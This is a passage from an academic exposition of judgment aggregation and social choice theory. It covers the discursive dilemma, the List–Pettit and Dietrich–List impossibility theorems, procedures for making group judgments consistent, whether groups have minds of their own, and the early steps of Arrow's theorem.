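Mongin objects that this generalization discards the distinction between the issues in a case and its outcome, which the doctrinal paradox depends on. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction among propositions that all have the same status. On his reading, List and Pettit treat the legal doctrine as one more proposition for the judges to vote on, though it may be closer to a rule or a command. The objection is serious for legal theory but matters less for group agency, because a group with contradictory judgments has trouble acting on them whichever ones it regards as premises.

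### The theorem of 2002

List and Pettit proved that a large family of aggregation rules, including majority voting, cannot avoid the dilemma.

Their theorem concerns a group of *n* members, where *n* is at least two. The members judge a set of propositions called the agenda, X. It contains at least two separate propositions, P and Q, their conjunction P ∧ Q ("P and Q"), and the negation (¬) of each proposition. In the lawsuit, P is the proposition that there was a valid contract, Q that the defendant breached it, and P ∧ Q amounts to liability.

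Member *i*'s judgment set Jᵢ contains the propositions she accepts. A list of all the members' judgment sets, (J₁, …, Jₙ), is a profile. An aggregation rule F turns each profile into a judgment set J for the group. List and Pettit ask for three properties of the group's judgments and three properties of the rule:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its negation. | For every φ in X, φ ∈ J or ¬φ ∈ J |
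| Consistency | The group never accepts both. | For no φ in X do both φ ∈ J and ¬φ ∈ J hold |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts everything on the agenda that follows from its judgments. | If J entails φ and φ ∈ X, then φ ∈ J |
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever judgments the members hold, if each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. | F has a value for every profile of such judgment sets |
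| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which judgments. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(Jπ(1), …, Jπ(n)) for every reordering π of the members |
| Systematicity | A single formula settles every proposition, using only the members' views on that proposition. | There is a function f such that, for every profile and every φ in X, φ ∈ J if and only if f(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1, where vᵢ = 1 if φ ∈ Jᵢ and vᵢ = 0 otherwise |

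Consistency here is weaker than in ordinary usage because it only forbids accepting both a proposition and its negation. A court that accepted P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) would satisfy it as long as the court did not infer P ∧ Q from P and Q. Deductive closure requires the court to make that inference, so it would accept both P ∧ Q and ¬(P ∧ Q).

List explains that systematicity combines two requirements. Issuewise independence requires that the group's view on a question depend only on the members' views on that question. Neutrality requires the group to use the same formula for every question, so a court could not use majority voting to decide about contracts and unanimity to decide about breaches. Majority voting is systematic, as are rules that require two thirds or unanimity, and even a rule of always siding with the minority.

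The theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all six conditions.

### Why the conditions clash

The lawsuit is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Universal domain requires the rule to give an answer for this profile.

1. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. If two propositions each have two supporters, the court must accept both or neither, whoever the supporters are.
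2. The contract, P, has two supporters, Judges A and C. The breach, Q, also has two, B and C. The denial of liability, ¬(P ∧ Q), has A and B. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them.
3. Suppose it accepts all three. P and Q together entail P ∧ Q, so deductive closure requires the court to accept P ∧ Q as well. It now accepts both P ∧ Q and its negation, which violates consistency.
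4. Suppose it accepts none of them. Since the court does not accept ¬(P ∧ Q), completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q. This entails P, so deductive closure requires it to accept P, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument does not depend on majority voting, which fails at step 3. A unanimity rule fails at step 4, because a court that required all three votes would neither accept liability nor deny it.

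The proof extends to any odd number of members. Each added pair of judges has one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, so P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) still have equal support. For an even number, a tie over P ∧ Q is enough, because the group must then accept both P ∧ Q and its negation, or neither.

The theorem assumes that every member is perfectly rational. List and Pettit point out that this makes the result stronger. A rule that fails for perfectly rational members will do no better when it must also handle less rational ones.

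### How reasonable the conditions are

List and Pettit find universal domain hard to dispute and anonymity compelling, but they admit that systematicity is demanding. Mongin is more critical and thinks systematicity has only technical advantages, because it ignores what the propositions mean. In his view, the dilemma is a trilemma, because a group that gave up systematicity could keep its judgments rational and still respond to its members.

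Mongin credits Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees with showing in 2006 that the impossibility remains even if anonymity is replaced with the much weaker requirement that the rule not be a dictatorship, meaning that no fixed member's judgments always settle the group's. An assembly that gave some delegates three votes and others one would still face contradictions or gaps in its judgments unless a single delegate decided everything. Other theorems in Mongin's survey drop neutrality between questions, keep independence, and add conditions on the agenda or the rule.

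The practical purpose of independence is to limit the power of whoever writes the questions. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, imagines a cabinet split into three equal camps. The first thinks that the government can afford a budget deficit, that if it can, it should spend more on education, and therefore that it should spend more. The second agrees about the deficit but rejects the other two propositions. The third accepts only the conditional one.

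If the chair asks about the deficit and education spending, two thirds of the ministers accept the deficit and two thirds reject higher spending. But if she asks about the deficit and the conditional proposition, two thirds accept each, and together these imply higher spending. The chair can therefore get the result she prefers by choosing which questions to ask, without changing any minister's mind.

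To prevent such tricks, Dietrich proposes a stronger form of independence that covers every proposition the agenda settles indirectly. He proves that, with universal domain and complete, consistent group judgments, the only rules that satisfy it are dictatorships and rules that give the same answers whatever the members think. This holds for any agenda with at least two propositions that are not trivially related. So the impossibility proved in 2002 is not due entirely to that theorem's special agenda, although Dietrich's wider result requires the stronger form of independence.

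### Estimates instead of yes-or-no answers

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that the contradictions also arise when members report their opinions more precisely than with a yes or no. In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP, and all agree that GDP equals productivity times employment.

| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
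|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's GDP estimate equals their productivity estimate multiplied by their employment estimate, but this does not hold for the panel's medians. The median productivity and employment estimates give a GDP of 106 × 26 = 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Averages do not match either, since average productivity and employment give 103 × 30 = 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

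The median fails because the expert in the middle changes between questions. Expert 3 has the middle figure for both productivity and employment but the lowest for GDP, where Expert 1 is in the middle. The average fails because an average of products does not generally equal the product of the averages. The emissions assembly would have the same problem if its forecasters separately estimated the world's output, its emissions per euro of output, and its total emissions.

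Dietrich and List prove that the problem goes well beyond medians and averages. In their Theorem 1, Jᵢ is member *i*'s set of estimates, and Jᵢ(x) is her value for the variable x. A set of estimates is consistent if it respects the agreed constraints. Three of their six conditions are close to those of 2002:

- Universality: F has a value for every profile of consistent estimates.
- Collective rationality: F always produces a consistent set of estimates.
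- Anonymity: F(J₁, …, Jₙ) stays the same if the members exchange their estimates.

The other three constrain how the rule responds to the members:

- Issuewise independence: if every member gives x the same value in two profiles, so that Jᵢ(x) = J′ᵢ(x) for all *i*, then the group does too, so that J(x) = J′(x).
- Pairwise neutrality: suppose a camp C submits the estimates J, everyone else submits J′, and the group adopts J. If the two sides had submitted each other's estimates, the group would have adopted J′.
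- Reinforcement monotonicity: if F(J₁, …, Jᵢ, …, Jₙ) = J and member *i* switches from Jᵢ to J, the group's estimates remain J.

Averaging violates the last condition. If four members estimate 10, 10, 20 and 20, the average is 15. If one of the members at 10 then adopts the group's figure of 15, the average rises to 16.25. The median violates only collective rationality, and a dictatorship violates only anonymity. No rule meets all six conditions when the problem is non-simple (Theorem 1).

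A problem is non-simple if some combination of values for three or more variables is impossible even though every smaller part of that combination is possible. In the forecast, productivity of 106,000 euros, employment of 26 million and GDP of 2,900 billion cannot all be correct, but any two of them could be. A panel that estimates the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit has a simple problem, because any conflict is between two values. With an odd number of experts, the median Celsius estimate always converts to the median Fahrenheit estimate.

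This theorem is in one respect harder to escape than List and Pettit's, because it does not require the same formula for every question. A panel could use one method for productivity and another for GDP and still fail. Dietrich and List acknowledge that issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity are the theorem's most questionable conditions. Estimates of productivity and employment are plainly relevant to GDP, so it is strange to ignore them when forming the panel's view of GDP. Dietrich and List defend the two conditions by proving that, under universality, a rule without them will sometimes let a member pull the result towards her own estimate by misreporting what she thinks.

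### How often majorities contradict themselves

Both theorems show that a rule with all the other properties must produce inconsistent or incomplete judgments for at least one profile, but it may work for most of them. In the lawsuit, each judge can hold any of four combinations of views on the two premises, so three judges can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Majority voting leads to a contradiction in only six of these, where one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach.

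Members who disagree sharply can still produce a consistent group judgment. In an example from List and Pettit, three people accept P and reject Q, while two others accept Q and reject P. The majority accepts P, rejects Q and rejects P ∧ Q, which is consistent.

The frequency of contradictions depends on how members form their views. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations, independently of the others, the probability of a contradiction would be about 9% for three members and would approach 25% for very large groups. Real judges do not form their views at random, and some knowledge can make contradictions more likely. Suppose both premises are true, each member of a large assembly has a 60% chance of recognizing each one, and all these judgments are independent. About 60% will accept each premise, but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% will accept both, so a contradiction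 is almost certain. If the chance rises to 80%, about 64% will accept both, and there will almost certainly be no contradiction.

Dietrich and List prove a more general result for the median rule. Contradictions become vanishingly rare as a group grows if its members are equally competent and their errors are statistically independent, meaning that, given the facts, one member's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each member must also be more likely than not to avoid overestimating any given variable, and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. The members with a 60% chance of recognizing each premise do not meet this condition, because it must hold for conclusions as well as premises. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since members of real groups talk to one another and rely on the same evidence.

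Even a modest risk of contradiction adds up over many decisions. If each case before the three judges carried the six-in-64 risk, the chance of at least one contradiction in ten unrelated cases would be about 63%. A jury that meets once may reasonably ignore the problem, but a court or an assembly that must act on its judgments for decades has good reason to give up one of the conditions, for instance by letting its votes on the premises decide the conclusion.

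## Procedures that make group judgments consistent, and their costs

The three judges in the contract case can avoid contradicting themselves in at least four ways. Judge A accepts only the contract, Judge B accepts only the breach, and Judge C accepts both and so finds the defendant liable. From these views, the four procedures produce different findings:

| Procedure | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
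|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion alone | No finding | No finding | No |
| Adopt the consistent set closest to the judges' views | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Accept only what more than two thirds of the judges accept | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Voting on the premises

Premise voting works here because the two premises are logically independent and together settle whether the defendant is liable. Since they are independent, any combination of answers is possible. The court deduces liability from those answers and never votes on it, so no vote on liability can conflict with the deduction.

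The disadvantage of premise voting is that the court may overrule most of its members. In the company whose employees consider giving up a pay rise, it overrules all of them. It can also block something that most members favour, as in an example that Pettit takes from Kornhauser and Sager. An appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground loses by two votes to one, so the court refuses a retrial that two of its three judges support.

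Whether premise voting gets more verdicts right depends on the facts of the case. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are statistically independent. If both premises are true, three judges who vote on the premises will find the defendant liable about 42% of the time, compared with 30% if they vote only on liability. If just one premise is true, the defendant is not liable, and premise voting gets this right about 77% of the time, compared with 85% for voting only on liability. Premise voting finds defendants liable more often in both cases because no single judge has to accept both premises.

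### Voting on the conclusion alone

If the judges vote only on liability, they reach a verdict that most of them support, but the court has no official reasons for it. If the same plaintiff sues next year over another breach of the same contract, the court will have to decide whether the contract was valid, and two of the three judges think it was. If someone then asks the court whether the defendant in the first case did what the contract forbade, two judges will say yes, and the court's answers will contradict its verdict that the defendant was not liable.

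Pettit thinks any group with a lasting purpose will face this problem, because its past judgments limit what it can consistently say about new questions. If the group always resolved contradictions by dropping an old commitment, nobody could rely on it. He concludes that such groups will usually have to treat their past judgments as premises and accept what follows from them.

If earlier votes bind later ones, their order can determine the outcome. Pettit's political party, for example, has one majority against raising taxes, another for more defence spending and a third for more spending on other things, but it can't do all three without borrowing. If it votes on taxes and defence first, it must cut other spending. If it votes on the two kinds of spending first, it must raise taxes, and if it votes on defence last, it must cut defence. Each programme follows two of the majority views and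 overrules the third, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the programme.

### Adopting the closest consistent set

A court could instead adopt the consistent set of answers that differs least from its members' own answers. The simplest measure of difference is the Hamming distance, which here is the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ. For each consistent set, the court adds up the distances to the three judges' answers, and it adopts the set with the lowest total.

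| Consistent set | From Judge A | From Judge B | From Judge C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each judge's own set ties for first place, so the court needs another rule to break the tie. Larger groups will usually have fewer ties. In the emissions assembly, 34 members accepted both premises for a limit of 30 billion tonnes, 33 accepted only the first and 33 accepted only the second. Accepting both premises and the limit gives a total distance of 132. The next best sets give 134, so the assembly would adopt the limit.

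As Dietrich and List note, distance-based rules always produce consistent judgments but violate issuewise independence, so the court's answer on liability depends partly on what the judges think about the contract. This seems reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to how many questions the court asks. Suppose the chair also asks whether the defendant owes damages, and everyone agrees that the answer must match the one on liability. The four totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6. Both of the closest sets now clear the defendant, although no judge has changed her mind and the new question adds nothing of substance.

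### Requiring a supermajority

The last procedure is to accept a proposition only if a large enough share of the members do. The share that guarantees consistency depends on *k*, the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda. In the contract case, that set contains the contract, the breach and the denial of liability, so *k* is 3. If every member's judgments are complete and consistent, the group's judgments will be consistent as long as it accepts only propositions with the support of more than (k − 1)/k of its members. For a group of *n* members, the proof runs as follows:

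1. Suppose the group accepts an inconsistent set of propositions. This must include some minimally inconsistent set of *m* propositions, where m ≤ k.
2. More than (k − 1)/k of the members accept each of these propositions, so fewer than n/k reject it.
3. The number of members who reject at least one of them is therefore less than m × n/k, which is at most *n*.
4. So at least one member rejects none of them. She accepts all *m* and contradicts herself, which is impossible because every member is consistent.

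A share of exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* is not enough. If a group splits into *k* equal camps, and each camp rejects a different proposition from the set and accepts the rest, every proposition has exactly that share of support. The three judges split this way, with one judge in each camp, so a rule of "at least two thirds" would not remove their contradiction.

For three judges, more than two thirds means all three. They disagree on every question in this case, so the court answers none of them. If the law requires a positive finding of liability, the defendant then goes free by default. The required share also rises with the number of connected questions. The employees' pay decision has three premises and a conclusion, so *k* is 4 and the required share is more than three quarters. With nine such premises, it would be more than 90%. Pettit sets unanimity aside as a solution because it would leave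 groups unable to agree on many pressing questions.

The assembly accepts both premises, because each has 67 votes out of 100, just over two thirds. Only 34 members support the limit, and the 66 who oppose it are just under two thirds, so the assembly neither accepts nor rejects it. Its judgments are consistent, but they leave out a conclusion that obviously follows from the premises. If the assembly draws that conclusion, it adopts a limit that most of its members oppose, as it would under premise voting.

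### Lying about the premises

Premise voting also gives members a reason to lie. In another of Pettit's cases, a defendant is liable if and only if his negligence caused the plaintiff's injury and he had a duty of care. Judge A accepts that his negligence caused the injury but thinks he had no duty of care, and she doesn't want him found liable.

| | Caused the injury? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
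|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, honestly | Yes | No | No |
| Judge A, strategically | No | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court if A is honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court if A is strategic | No | Yes | No |

Judge A gets the verdict she wants by voting against causation. The court therefore holds that negligence did not cause the injury, though two of its three judges think it did. Later cases may build on that finding.

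Dietrich and List define such opportunities for any question *x* whose possible answers have an order, such as numbers, or yes and no written as 1 and 0. If everyone is honest, the group's answer is J(x) and member *i*'s own answer is Jᵢ(x). She can manipulate the result if the two differ and some dishonest set of answers would change the group's answer to J′(x), where:

J′(x) < J(x) if Jᵢ(x) < J(x), and J′(x) > J(x) if Jᵢ(x) > J(x)

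Judge A's lie changes the group's answer on liability from J(x) = 1 to J′(x) = 0, which matches her own answer, Jᵢ(x) = 0.

Two theorems in their 2026 paper show how hard it is to remove these opportunities. Under Theorem 2, any non-manipulable rule that satisfies universality must also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. If independence fails, someone can sometimes influence the answer to one question by lying about another, as Judge A does. If reinforcement monotonicity fails, someone can sometimes influence an answer by lying about that question itself. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 12 and 20, and the panel takes the average, 14. The third expert can raise the average to 20 by reporting 38. If the panel instead takes the median, 12, she can't change it by reporting a higher number.

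By Theorem 3, no non-manipulable rule for a non-simple problem satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. This is because such a rule would, by Theorem 2, also satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity, and by Theorem 1 all six properties are incompatible.

Distance-based rules, like premise voting, can let a judge change the outcome by lying about her views. If Judge A in the contract case pretends to reject the contract as well as the breach, she breaks the three-way tie in favour of a set of judgments that clears the defendant. Conclusion voting and supermajority rules resist this kind of lie because each answer depends only on the votes on that question. However, they escape the theorem only by leaving some questions unanswered.

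Dietrich and List point out that members who could change the outcome by voting insincerely won't necessarily do so. It depends on what they know about the other votes and whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. Under premise voting, however, Judge A doesn't need to know how her colleagues will vote. If liability requires every premise, another vote against a premise can only help to clear the defendant. A judge who cares only about clearing the defendant can therefore safely reject every premise. The main safeguards are her honesty and the embarrassment of having to defend her vote in a written opinion.

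### When the group learns something new

A procedure can produce consistent judgments today and still respond badly to news tomorrow. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, compare two ways in which a group can take in new information. The members can revise their own judgments and then vote again, or the group can revise the judgments it has already adopted. A rule is dynamically rational, relative to a method of revision, if both ways always give the same result. If J|p stands for the judgment set J after its holder learns *p*, the requirement is:

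F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p

Their example can describe three experts who judge whether carbon dioxide has passed a certain level, whether passing that level would melt the Arctic ice by 2050, and whether the ice will in fact melt by then. At first they all think carbon dioxide is below the level. Then they learn that it is above it. The arrows show what changes:

| | Level passed? | Would passing it melt the ice? | Will the ice melt? |
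|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | No → Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert 2 | No → Yes | Yes | No → Yes |
| Expert 3 | No → Yes | No | No |
| Majority | No → Yes | No | No → Yes |

Expert 1 expected the ice to melt for some other reason. Expert 2 thought that passing the level would melt it, so on hearing the news she concludes that it will melt. If the panel votes again, it now predicts that the ice will melt. But if the panel only revises its earlier majority judgments, it still predicts that the ice will survive, because it had denied that passing the level would melt the ice.

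Dietrich and List prove that this problem is widespread. They make three modest demands on the method of revision:

- An agent accepts what it learns.
- An agent changes nothing if it already accepted the news.
- A complete and consistent set of judgments remains so.

On any non-simple agenda, no uniform threshold short of unanimity is dynamically rational under any such method. The supermajority rule that guaranteed consistency is therefore not dynamically rational unless it requires unanimity. A more general theorem extends this result to every systematic rule that accepts all rational profiles, gives more than one possible result, never drops a proposition because it gains support, and is not an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a rule under which the group accepts exactly what some fixed set of members unanimously accept.

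The contract case shows why majority voting fails. Suppose all the judges learn that the contract was valid. The court had already accepted this, so its judgments should not change. But Judge B had rejected the contract, and she cannot simply add its validity to her other views. If she still accepts that there was a breach, she must now accept liability, which gives liability a majority. If she instead stops accepting that there was a breach, that judgment loses its majority. Either way, a new vote will change the court's judgments.

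A mismatch of this kind gives power to anyone who controls when the group votes. A chair who knows what a forthcoming report contains could hold the vote before or after its publication, depending on which result she prefers. A group could decide to vote only once, either before any news arrives or after all of it has. If it voted before the news, its later judgments would no longer reflect what its members think, and if it waited, it would have no judgments until the end. Neither policy makes much sense for a permanent assembly, which never stops receiving news.

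Premise voting avoids the problem if the judges also revise their views premise by premise. When Judge B learns that the contract was valid, she changes her answer about the contract, keeps her view that there was a breach, and deduces that the defendant is liable. The court had already accepted that the contract was valid, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is liable, and a new vote confirms all three. Dietrich and List prove that this works generally, provided that learning the same thing twice has no further effect and that the court adopts any answer to a premise that all the judges share. If the premises are also logically independent and determine the answers to all the other questions, the group's judgments are complete and consistent.

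The matching method of revision has a drawback when the new information concerns a conclusion. Suppose the court has found that there was no breach and then learns from a completely reliable source that the defendant is liable. A method that derives everything from the premises may leave the finding about the breach unchanged, in which case the court will still conclude that the defendant is not liable. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this drawback is.

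They also find that majority voting, with a suitable method of revision, is dynamically rational if the propositions can be arranged from left to right so that each member accepts an unbroken run of them. The majority's judgments then match those of a member in the middle, both before and after the news. But members' views may not line up in this way, and the three judges' views do not.

### Deliberating about which judgment to give up

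Pettit's preferred alternative is for the members to notice the contradiction and decide together what to do about it. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, discusses a version from List and Pettit's book called the straw-vote procedure. A group that follows it would do roughly this:

1. It takes a provisional vote on each question as it arises.
2. The members check whether the result fits the judgments that the group has already adopted.
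3. If it does not, they list the ways to restore consistency, including changes to old judgments as well as to the new one.
4. They discuss these options and vote on which to adopt.

The three judges could make their judgments consistent by giving up the finding of a contract, giving up the finding of breach, or accepting liability. If the finding of breach rests on one unreliable witness while the contract has a clear signature, they might agree to give up the breach. Another court with the same provisional votes but a better witness might accept liability instead. The procedure can therefore use information that a fixed formula ignores, such as the strength of the evidence for each finding. Dietrich and List think their results on learning support the same general lesson, that groups find it hard to be rational merely by adding up their members' attitudes, without some group deliberation.

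Deliberation has costs too. It takes time, and the members must be willing to defend a judgment that some of them still reject. The final vote can also go wrong, as Flanagan points out, because majorities may prefer one repair to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the contract case, this happens if the judges rank the repairs like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
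|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Give up the breach | Give up the contract | Accept liability |
| Judge B | Give up the contract | Accept liability | Give up the breach |
| Judge C | Accept liability | Give up the breach | Give up the contract |

Two judges would rather give up the finding of breach than the finding of a contract, two would rather give up the finding of a contract than accept liability, and two would rather accept liability than give up the finding of breach. These rankings are plausible, since each judge's first choice is the repair that matches her own views. In trying to resolve its contradictory judgments, the court has ended up with cyclical preferences, and it will need a tie-breaking rule or more discussion to choose a repair.

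### Does such a group have a mind of its own?

Anthony Quinton held in the 1970s that attributing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of attributing it to all or most of its members. Pettit rejects this view, partly because of cases like the pay sacrifice. He accepts that the employees' company could not exist without its members, but he argues that it forms attitudes that can differ sharply from theirs, so it makes sense to count it as a further subject with its own judgments and intentions.

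The example refutes Quinton's simple version, but it supports a more limited conclusion than Pettit's language might suggest. The company's view of the sacrifice follows from the employees' views of the three premises, rather than from their views of the sacrifice itself. Anyone who knew the voting rule and all the votes could calculate it. In this sense the company's judgment still reduces to its members' attitudes, although not question by question.

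List and Pettit want a stronger conclusion, and Flanagan reconstructs their argument for it in three steps:

1. If all the group intentions that people identify are rational, then some of them are not determined by the members' attitudes according to a rule.
2. All the group intentions that people identify are rational.
3. Therefore, some of them are not determined by a rule.

The first step relies on the impossibility theorems and on the assumption that people successfully identify group intentions in ordinary talk. On this reading, a rational group must be consistent and must also have reflected on which of its attitudes to revise. Premise voting removes contradictions automatically, without this reflection. The straw-vote procedure would provide it, but people don't usually rely on such procedures when they say what a group intends. After judges publish their opinions, for instance, they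 don't hold another vote on which majority view to withdraw.

Flanagan objects that the first step depends on an unstated assumption, which he thinks is false, that people can identify a group's intention even if no rule determines it. We can learn what a prime minister intends without knowing anything about her brain, because she can tell us or her spokesman. A group can't tell its spokesperson what it intends, so the spokesperson has to work that out from the members' votes, which is possible only for someone who knows which votes are sufficient. So any group intention that people can identify must follow from a rule. Since no acceptable rule guarantees rationality, Flanagan concludes that some group intentions are not fully rational.

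He supports this with the way people treat courts. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the United States Supreme Court's verdict did not fit the majority views on the reasons for it. Justice Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but people still regard the verdict as the court's. Flanagan suggests that group intentions need only meet a weaker standard, which would rule out circular preferences but allow an intention to conflict with the group's beliefs.

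Pettit could respond that a court like this has issued a verdict without forming an intention. According to Flanagan, he claimed in an earlier paper only that groups must reason as groups to have intentions, so some groups may have none. This response would protect the link between agency and rationality, but it would dismiss some of the ordinary talk about groups that List and Pettit hoped to vindicate.

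A better reply challenges the claim that groups cannot speak for themselves. A supplier who receives a signed order from a company knows that the company intends to buy, even if she has no idea how its board votes. She can check this against the company's later conduct, such as whether it pays and whether it complains when the goods are late. Pettit holds that a well-integrated group's conduct shows its representations and goals in this way. Flanagan doubts that behaviour alone could reveal anything as specific as a decision to offer a particular contract. But besides being evidence of a decision, a signed order commits the company, much as a promise commits the person who makes it. The supplier does need to know that the signer had authority, which depends on a rule about who may speak for the company. That rule need not be a formula that derives the company's intentions from its members'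 attitudes.

The reply weakens Flanagan's objection but doesn't prove that group intentions are irreducible, because an intention may follow from a rule even if outsiders can identify it without knowing the rule. Flanagan notes that List and Pettit's own example of a straw vote is a kind of rule, since the members' votes on what to revise settle the matter. List and Pettit also accept that a group's agency depends wholly on how its members behave and organize themselves. They can therefore defend only the more limited claim that nobody can work out a rational group's judgment on a question just from what its members think about that question. A power company that wants to know whether the emissions assembly will lower its limit may learn more from the assembly's past rulings and official forecast than from asking all hundred members what limit they favour.

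## Whether a group can have coherent preferences

The Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 the problem that the three judges ran into when they ranked their repairs in a circle. A majority's preferences can be cyclic even when every voter's are transitive. A court can sometimes leave a question about a contract unanswered, but a group that has to pick one of several options needs some way to compare them.

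### Leading a majority in a circle

Suppose that the emissions assembly hands the choice of a yearly limit to a committee of three, who rank the options (in billions of tonnes) like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Jonas | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Karim | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Karim's ranking is unusual but not foolish. He would rather adapt to warming than prevent it, but if the world is going to pay for prevention, he wants a limit strict enough to work. Ines and Karim prefer 20 to 30, Ines and Jonas prefer 30 to 40, and Jonas and Karim prefer 40 to 20.

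A chair who controls the order of the votes could exploit this. Suppose the limit is now 40, she charges the committee's budget $1 million for every change, and each member cares much more about the limit than about the money.

1. She proposes 30 in place of 40. Ines and Jonas vote for it.
2. She proposes 20 in place of 30. Ines and Karim vote for it.
3. She proposes 40 in place of 20. Jonas and Karim vote for it.

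The limit is back at 40 and the committee has lost $3 million, which all three members regret. Like Gustafsson's academic, they could protect themselves by looking ahead. If Ines knows that the committee will go from 20 back to 40, she will side with Jonas at the second vote and keep the limit at 30, so the committee pays only once.

But looking ahead doesn't remove the chair's power. Without charging anything, she can put two limits to a vote and then set the winner against the third. If the members vote sincerely, the limit that enters last always wins, so she can get 30 by starting with 40 against 20. If they vote strategically, a different limit may win, but the result will still depend on the order she chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Buchanan had objected to judging societies by standards meant for individuals, and Arrow replied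 in 1963 that transitivity matters because it makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to it.

Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options without ties in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a cycle rises from under 6% for three voters to nearly 9% for very large groups, and it also rises with the number of options. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer.

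### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet studied one voting method. Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked which of all possible methods have certain attractive properties. In his framework, x Rᵢ y means that member *i* likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that she strictly prefers x. An aggregation rule turns a profile of individual rankings, (R₁, …, Rₙ), into a group preference R, whose strict part is P. Arrow imposed five conditions:

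| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever complete and transitive rankings the members have. | R exists for every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) of such rankings |
| Ordering | The group's preference is complete and transitive. | For all x, y and z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Pareto condition | If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group. | If x Pᵢ y for every *i*, then x P y |
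| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. | If every Rᵢ orders x and y as R*ᵢ does, then R orders x and y as R* does |
| Non-dictatorship | No fixed member's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no *d* such that x P_d y implies x P y for every profile and all x and y |

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite group of two or more members satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. Any four of them can be satisfied together. Majority voting violates only ordering, "adopt the chair's ranking" violates only non-dictatorship, and a rule that ranks 20 above 30 above 40 whatever the members think violates only the Pareto condition.

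The most disputed condition is independence. The Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, violates it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 voters rank four options, with four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on. Option z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who already prefers x to z, then moves x from second place to first and z from third place to last. Now x wins by 52 to 51, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

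Arrow defended independence by arguing that if a candidate dies after the polls close, the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this example supports the condition. The death changes the available options, whereas independence concerns changes in voters' preferences. A better reason to want independence is that a voter under the Borda count can help her favourite by insincerely ranking its closest rival last. This is a practical reason, and a group whose members vote honestly could reasonably do without the condition.

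### Why only a dictator is left

The usual proof defines a coalition as decisive if, for any two options x and y, the group prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the whole group is decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive member.

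It begins by showing that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over all pairs. Suppose that the collective prefers x to y whenever everyone in a coalition G does and everyone outside G prefers y to x. Let z be any third option.

1. Consider a profile in which everyone in G ranks x above y and y above z. Everyone outside G puts y above both x and z, but may rank x and z either way.
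2. The group prefers x to y, because G gets its way on that pair. It prefers y to z, because every member does.
3. By transitivity, the group prefers x to z.
4. Nothing in the profile restricts how the members outside G rank x and z. By independence, the group must therefore prefer x to z whenever everyone in G does, whatever the others think about any option.

A similar profile shows that the group prefers z to y whenever everyone in G does. Everyone in G ranks z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks x below both z and y. The group prefers z to x by the Pareto condition and x to y because everyone in G does, so it prefers z to y. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair of options, so G is decisive.

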